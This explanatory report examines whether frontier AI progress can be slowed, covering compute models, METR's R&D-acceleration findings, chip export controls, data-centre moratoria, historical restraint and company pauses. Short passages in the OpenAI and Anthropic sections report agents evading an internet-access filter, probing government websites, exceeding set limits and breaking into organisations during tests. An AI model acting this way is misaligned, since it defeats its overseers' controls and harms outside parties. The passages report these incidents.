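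These numbers hold only if algorithms improve at the same rate however fast compute grows. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. Going from fivefold to 2.5-fold compute growth a year cuts the logarithmic growth rate by 43%, and a 43% cut to the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress brings it down from threefold to about 1.9-fold a year. The target is then about 4.5 years away, a delay of nearly two years instead of ten or eleven months.

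### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Most of these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI models now do a large part of it, methods could improve faster even with the same chips.

People who use AI are poor judges of how much it helps them. In an early 2025 METR study, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points, according to a survey report from May (METR, 2026). In February, METR (2026) explained that a follow-up experiment was likely to have understated the speed-up, because it was probably missing the most active AI users and the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

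Another approach is to work backwards from output, as Thomas Kwa did in a calculation published in July by METR (2026). He started from an eightfold rise in the amount of code written at Anthropic. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula implies that research output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him.

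METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study so far. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it, examined data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

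Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judges the pace to have roughly doubled on well-defined tasks, though the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year's progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but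 METR treats this as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

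METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### A faster pace or a runaway loop

AI could double the speed of research once without setting off the runaway loop that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. In the version of their equations that includes researchers, labour has a share α in the search for methods. When AI models do that work, and the amount they do rises in proportion to A, progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up without limit only if α × λ/β is greater than 1. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which give a product of about 0.64. With these values AI still helps, but each gain in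 methods leads to a smaller one, and in the long run growth depends on chips again. The estimates come from one company in a period when its researchers were human, so they are weak evidence about AI labour. If λ/β were 1.5, the product would be just over 1.

AI does not yet appear to be improving itself in a loop at Anthropic either. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. On 30 November Amodei said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

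METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but one year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence for that conclusion.

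Even without a loop, a speed-up like Anthropic's would make a hardware limit less effective. If overall progress in the example with a 1,000-fold target became 1.9 times as fast while compute still grew fivefold a year, better methods would have to supply all the extra progress. They would need to improve about 34-fold a year instead of threefold. Slowing compute growth to 2.5-fold would then delay the target by two and a half months instead of ten or eleven. With METR's low figure of 1.3, the delay would be about six months, and with its high figure of 3, about one month.

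This calculation again assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. But AI research assistants and their experiments both run on chips. If companies had to divide chips among assistants, experiments and customers, a limit on compute could also slow the search for better methods, which would make the delay longer.

If compute remains the bottleneck, a 2027 limit on new hardware could still be delaying capabilities well into the 2030s. If AI models can keep improving AI on chips that companies already own, the limit would matter only until that process starts. After that, only restrictions on how companies use their existing chips could slow progress much.

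## What have governments slowed so far?

Governments have restricted chips and data-centre sites, two inputs to frontier AI. The US government limits chip exports to keep advanced computing power away from China, while American states and towns have paused data centres mainly because of electricity bills, water use and noise. Hardly any of these measures were meant to slow AI as a whole, but they are the closest thing to experiments on its timing. Measuring their effect on timing requires estimating what would have happened without them, since some blocked projects would have failed anyway and chips that cannot go to one country usually go to another.

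### Export controls on chips

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with chip-to-chip connections slowed to just within the limits. A year later the department barred these too, and Nvidia released the much weaker H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

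In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January: China could receive no more than half as many chips as US customers, each chip had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government took a 25% tariff. Officials also disagreed about how fast to move. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

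Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or 80,000 to 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so this stock has more than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped. A looser American rule would therefore have changed little for much of 2026.

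A day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting another route, renting chips abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, or from about 20 other listed countries, access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. They also need one for most chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can measure the effect yet. The department also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced and which would have capped chip exports to most countries.

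### Did the controls shrink Chinese training runs?

Chinese developers have used smuggled and rented chips to replace some of those they could not buy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company now suspected of smuggling, also rents out chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

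Renting chips remotely may matter more than smuggling them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, another think tank, thinks remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's does, losing a quarter of it would set the country back by just under four months, and losing a third by a little over five. These are upper limits, because some data centres will get licences and some customers will find other suppliers.

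Singh also cites a post on X by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. The companies could have rented such chips abroad without breaking the rules then in force. If DePue is right, the controls did not keep the best hardware from China's leading developers, though they probably made it scarcer and more expensive.

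Direct evidence about the training runs is thin, and much of it concerns DeepSeek. The company trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of export limits. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In their report on V3.2 a year later, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. A developer has some reason to blame its hardware, but this admission is specific and technical, and it fits the theory that larger training runs produce models with more knowledge.

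The clearest report of a delay is from the Financial Times, which wrote in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but it went back to Nvidia's for the training. So both the Chinese and American governments contributed to the delay. Without American export controls, Beijing would have had less reason to push Huawei's chips, but it might have pushed them anyway.

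Nobody has shown that the controls delayed the frontier as a whole, and they may have brought it slightly forward. The investment bank Jefferies thinks the November rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, but Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. While TSMC and the memory makers cannot meet demand, a chip that does not go to a Chinese company can go to another buyer, and American frontier companies are among the highest bidders. The controls suggest that a government can delay one country's developers, but China falling further behind would not mean that the world's most capable models arrive later.

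### The Texas pause

Data-centre restrictions apply to American companies too, so they could in principle slow the leading developers. Texas is the most important case, because OpenAI's Abilene site is there and the pause covered most of the state's grid.

Texas paused approvals for data centres twice in 2026, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting for a grid connection. The same day the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. It also suspended Batch Zero, its first joint study of very large power users. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to withhold permits for data centres.

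The permit pause lasted eight weeks. Environmental groups found that the agency was still clearing some construction permits during the pause. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Normal reviews resumed on 16 November, and one of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause has lasted longer. By 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it, and state regulators were due to discuss the audit on 17 December, four and a half months after the pause began.

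Projects below 75 MW could still connect, and a site that runs entirely on its own power plant does not need a grid connection. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, argues that the projects being built in Texas are mostly those with their own power and a customer. At Abilene, six of the eight buildings were ready by 10 September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, while both pauses were in effect. They added about 200 MW.

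The number of projects on hold probably overstates how much construction is being delayed. ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests in August, about 90% of them from data centres. They totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of this demand would never arrive. In September, ERCOT provisionally put only 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier, and it excluded 373 projects from Batch Zero.

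Such a queue can shrink quickly, as it did in Ohio. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists a moratorium by the utility AEP Ohio, which refused new data-centre connections until July 2025. When it reopened with a rule that customers must pay for most of the power they reserve, requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the companies behind the missing 17 gigawatts were evidently not ready to pay.

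How long the pause delayed a serious Texas project depends on what else the project was waiting for. A project that had its chips and transformers ready in August and lacked only ERCOT's approval lost at least four months, but few projects can have been that close to ready. One that needed another two years of construction may not have been delayed at all by a study that finished four months late. If the pause continues, more projects could end up waiting only for approval. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised to keep data centres on hold until the legislature passes stricter laws.

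### Moratoria in other states and towns

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year suspension of environmental permits for data centres that would use more than 50 MW, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). New York had not attracted the largest data centres, according to Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026), so the effect on frontier AI is probably close to zero.

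Maine's legislature had passed a stricter bill in the spring. It would have stopped new data centres above 20 MW until October 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it to save a project in a town that had lost its mill. A statewide pause was easy to accept in New York because few large projects were waiting there.

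New Mexico will be a better test. Its governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large data centres on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing an 18-month moratorium, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The pause might not apply to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in the state for Oracle and OpenAI, because it covers only "new" projects. Some legislators who helped bring Jupiter to the state now support a moratorium.

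Local restrictions are far more common. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local measures on data centres that they decided in 2026 up to early November (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Even Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, voted in September to pause new applications (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

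Most of these measures are short. Of 37 active moratoria listed in Interconnected's *Tracking the bipartisan punching bag*, three were permanent bans and most of the others ran for a year. Oakland chose 45 days (La Nación, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*) and Denton, Texas, chose 90 (CBS News, *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*). State law often protects projects that already have permits, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The same article mentions early signs that the restrictions raise the value of sites with permits and power, which helps companies that secured theirs early.

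Some local governments have adopted moratoria on data centers before receiving any proposal to build one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, and one of about five years in Independence County, Arkansas. These may deter developers later, but they have not yet delayed any known project.

### Projects stopped, delayed or moved

Data Center Watch, a research group that sells project-level data, publishes the most widely quoted counts. Its *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. The group's figures for the second quarter were 45 projects and $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The figures for the same quarter of 2025 were 20 projects and $96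 billion, according to Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026). The number of projects blocked or delayed therefore more than doubled in a year, but their average value fell from $4.8 billion to $1.5 billion. The giant campuses that matter most for training seem to make up a smaller share of the total than before.

The $198 billion for the first half of 2026 is large even beside the $745 billion that the biggest cloud companies were expected to invest during the year, but the two figures measure different things. A project's value covers several years of spending, much of which might never have happened. The public summaries put cancelled projects in the same category as those delayed by two months, and they don't show how many developers moved their projects elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project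 that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis.

Projects also run late for reasons unrelated to protests. *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, reports that Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the US data center capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about half of that planned for 2028. So some of the projects that opponents delayed would probably have opened late anyway. The article also reports that banks now check local support before they lend, which could delay projects that don't appear in any count.

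Construction of the largest AI data centres has not visibly slowed. The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that moratoria will not slow projects already under construction. The lack of a visible slowdown is to be expected in 2026 whether or not the restrictions work, because today's record sites got their permits before the backlash, and a campus that loses its permit now would have opened in 2028 or later.

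A national moratorium would stop developers from avoiding one state's restrictions by moving to another, which is why the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the AI industry, wants one. The campaign group Food and Water Watch has also called for one. Developers could still build abroad, but finding power, permits and export licences for tens of gigawatts there would take longer than moving out of Memphis. A national moratorium is the only data-centre measure on offer that would affect every leading American company at the same time. President Trump is not going to sign one; he has said that communities that oppose data centres want to end up "backwards and poor".

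### Earlier technologies

Chip controls and moratoria are recent, so evidence about the longer-term effects of restraint has to come from other fields. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccines. She concludes that slowing a technology down is common. She says she guessed at the technologies' economic value, and she does not estimate how long each delay lasted, so the individual cases need a closer look.

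In July 1974, eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers complied for seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk. The US government issued its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years. Bacteria were producing human insulin in a laboratory by 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982, so the pause delayed research by months, perhaps by a year or two for some experiments.

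The rules also influenced which method succeeded first. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use the human insulin gene and had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to work with it. Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically, which the rules barely restricted, and made human insulin first. Limiting one method can push researchers to a better one, much as Barnett's findings suggest that developers short of chips might still find better algorithms.

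The US government's pause on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, lasted longer. In October 2014 the White House suspended federal funding for such work on influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses. The National Institutes of Health first stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for risky proposals. The remaining 11 projects lost up to three years. Laboratories with private or foreign money could continue, but few had enough to take over the suspended work, so the pause probably delayed the research itself.

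Human cloning is the strongest success. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, though the United States has no federal ban and the UN's declaration against it is not binding. Grace sees this as restraint without any explicit agreement between countries. She puts the genetic editing of embryos in the same group. When a Chinese scientist produced edited babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. It is less certain how much the cloning bans achieved, because cloning often fails in animals and can produce sick offspring, and few people want a cloned child. There might have been very few cloned humans even without any law.

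Restraint had a large effect on nuclear power despite strong demand, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of cost. American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity demand had been growing more slowly than utilities expected, interest rates were high, and new safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Protest and regulation probably kept the industry small for decades after that. But restraint in one country did little to stop building in another. France kept building through the 1980s and came to get around 70% of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last three in 2023.

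An attempt to slow development of the hydrogen bomb failed. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic bomb test, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build it. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had one of comparable design by 1955. Soviet physicists had started their own work before Truman decided, so American restraint alone would probably have delayed only the American bomb.

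### Do useful technologies arrive anyway?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a "technological completion conjecture" that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless technological development stops altogether. If the conjecture is true, a permanent ban on advanced AI would fail unless it stopped science in general. But the conjecture includes no dates, so it is compatible with a delay of two years or two centuries. Bostrom has also argued for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, which would be pointless if nobody could influence the order.

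Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI models, defends a stronger version in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. The essay argues that physics and economics largely fix the order in which humanity discovers technologies, so AI that can do all human work will come whatever any one company or country decides. As evidence, it cites inventors who often make the same discovery independently within a few years of each other, and civilisations that developed similar tools without any contact. Mechanize earns money by bringing such AI closer, which is a reason to check its argument carefully.

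Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no individual inventor is indispensable, but weaker evidence that a limit on all of them would fail. Inventors who make the same discovery at the same time usually have the same materials and earlier results, and if those had arrived ten years later, the discovery would have too. Frontier AI companies likewise rely on TSMC's chips and the same three suppliers of advanced memory. Mechanize's examples are therefore a strong argument against asking one company to stop, but a much weaker one against limiting chips for everyone.

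Grace replies with cases in which people were slow to develop a valuable technology even though nobody was stopping them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She also thinks people in AI tend to treat any force, however small, as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay at all.

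Penicillin is an awkward comparison for AI in 2026. Fleming's discovery was developed slowly partly because hardly anyone was working on it, whereas the largest technology companies are spending most of their spare cash on AI. A defender of Mechanize's view could also say that cloning and nuclear power mostly offered things people could get in other ways, namely children and electricity, while AI that could do any job would have no close substitute.

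Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in his 2022 essay *Paths Untaken* that we probably underestimate how often people have held back from developing technologies, even ones that looked inevitable at the time. Abandoned technologies leave few traces for historians to study, and governments often kept military projects secret. This weakens any argument that starts from a list of inventions that did arrive, but it does not show how often restraint succeeded when a rival was close behind.

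### Where frontier AI fits

Like nuclear power, frontier AI requires enormous sites, a lot of capital, and permits that a government can refuse, and people often dislike living next to its facilities. But a reactor has to be connected to the people who use its electricity, while a model trained in New Mexico can serve customers in New York. This makes local opposition much less effective against AI than it was against reactors.

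Like Berg's letter, the call from AI employees for tools to pace development came from people who understood the work they wanted to limit. But Berg's group could describe the experiments they meant in a few lines, and laboratories could make many of them safer with sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. Frontier developers cannot predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. The biologists also gave up very little, since the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974. AI companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars and have far more customers than human cloning ever did. Each new model earns money long before anyone reaches the capabilities that critics fear most.

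The hydrogen bomb is the most troubling comparison for supporters of restraint. The US and Chinese governments both see AI as a source of military and economic power, and neither wants to pause and then find that the other continued. One important difference is that Chinese developers still depend heavily on chips that American companies design and TSMC makes, whereas the Soviet Union could make its own bomb materials by 1950. American officials therefore have a means of slowing their rival that Truman lacked. They have used it to slow China while their own companies sped up, and it becomes less useful for slowing both countries as Huawei improves its chips.

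## Can AI companies slow themselves down?

A frontier company can postpone its own training run without a new law or anyone's permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back in 2026. But a company that delays bears almost all the losses, in sales and perhaps its lead, while everyone shares the gain in safety. Each company therefore has a reason to delay less than they would all choose together.

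### The race in a model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how large that difference could be. The model follows three companies through takeoff, defined as the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies choose. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing takeoff earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize.

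A company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Racing companies settle at the pace where

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole takeoff. N is the number of companies, and r is the discount rate, the value a payoff loses by arriving a month later. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize.

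The first term multiplies r by N because each company counts only one Nth of the danger its own speed creates. The second term reflects how far it would fall behind its rivals. With Gan's values (three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that slows all three equally, no company falls behind and all the danger counts, so the threshold is r, or 0.25%. Racing companies would therefore reject a month of delay even if it removed 30 times as much danger as it would need to remove to be worthwhile under the common rule.

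| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

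Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three companies would race at that speed. Gan therefore assumes the race and uses the model to estimate how far a common rule would slow it. The estimated slowdown is close to a halt, with only 0.06% of compute spent on capability research. This result depends on companies learning from safety research. If they learned nothing from it, even a common rule would not slow them down. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the threshold for racing companies falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the threshold under the common rule.

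In the model, one company holding back alone reduces the risk, but not by much. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. If the prize were smaller, a modest cut by one company would make its rivals speed up. Halving a company's research share from 50% to 25% also lengthens takeoff by only about four months, partly because the company's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

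Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in the model they race as before. With the model's invented inputs, if audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would put more compute into capability research. A common rule that delays takeoff by a year would instead lower it to 47%, so the fivefold increase in safety work does almost as much good as the delay.

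The companies could also remove the incentive to race by publishing every capability finding immediately, because then nobody could get ahead. In practice they would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

### OpenAI's pauses

Altman told reporters that the July break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. The company also slowed other development and paused work on Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

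The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. On 30 November OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how long it had lasted or quantify that cost.

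OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. The test result was enough to change the release date, without prior harm to anyone outside the company.

The pauses disrupted OpenAI's schedule, but its rivals kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident with the filter, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Customers who wanted a newer model could go elsewhere, and there is little sign that frontier models as a whole arrived later.

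### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor described the purpose as avoiding slower development. The condition follows from the incentive problem, since a company without a lead falls behind if it stops, and a rival trains a similar model anyway.

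Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from Tech Trenches, a technology blog whose author distrusts the company. If Amodei is right about the lead, the delay probably postponed the release of the most capable model, although Anthropic already had the capability.

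In August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier RL environments (the simulated tasks it trains models on) for several weeks. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, so an incident probably played a part in these decisions too.

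The most recent announced delay to training is also the longest. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company wanted to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. It is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. The leaders' time is probably harder to replace than six weeks of computing time.

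Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one. But on 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it said were better at coding, reasoning and understanding images. The frontier of Anthropic's released models therefore advanced in the month when the company was supposed to start the delayed run.

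In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. It is unclear how long the delay was. Zuckerberg did not support a collective slowdown. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers will never buy a dangerous product, according to *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, on the French site Clubic. If he is right, a delay may cost a company less than an unsafe release would. But his argument works best for dangers to the buyer, and Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents, was not their customer.

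### How much time is that?

A company acting alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the next company. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay could delay the frontier by six weeks. If it is two weeks ahead, a rival would overtake it, and the frontier would be delayed by two weeks at most. Mathur reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Even if Anthropic leads, the effect is probably smaller than six weeks, because the run can start in January with better methods and more chips.

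Anthropic's other new measure, a waiting period, is a much weaker delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and that no progress happens during each wait. The rule would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

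Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. Going without it for 14 days then delays progress by a little over two days, or about two weeks over six generations. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the total would be 42 days. The rule is easier to defend as a way to make time for testing, since it gives staff two weeks to examine a model before they use it to help build the next one.

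Häggström's deeper, moral objection is that a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause altogether as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

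Amodei also thinks responsible behaviour spreads. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an interest in believing this, but some commitments do seem to spread. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and the White House Accord later encouraged similar steps. But hosting an evaluator reduces a company's lead far less than waiting six weeks would. Gan's model predicts that this kind of safety measure can spread while speed stays the same.

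### Can outsiders check?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see pretraining start. Tech Trenches complains that the company supplies the only evidence of both the plan and the delay, and alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, since Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. Amodei has not said that anyone will check which jobs use a new model during the two weeks.

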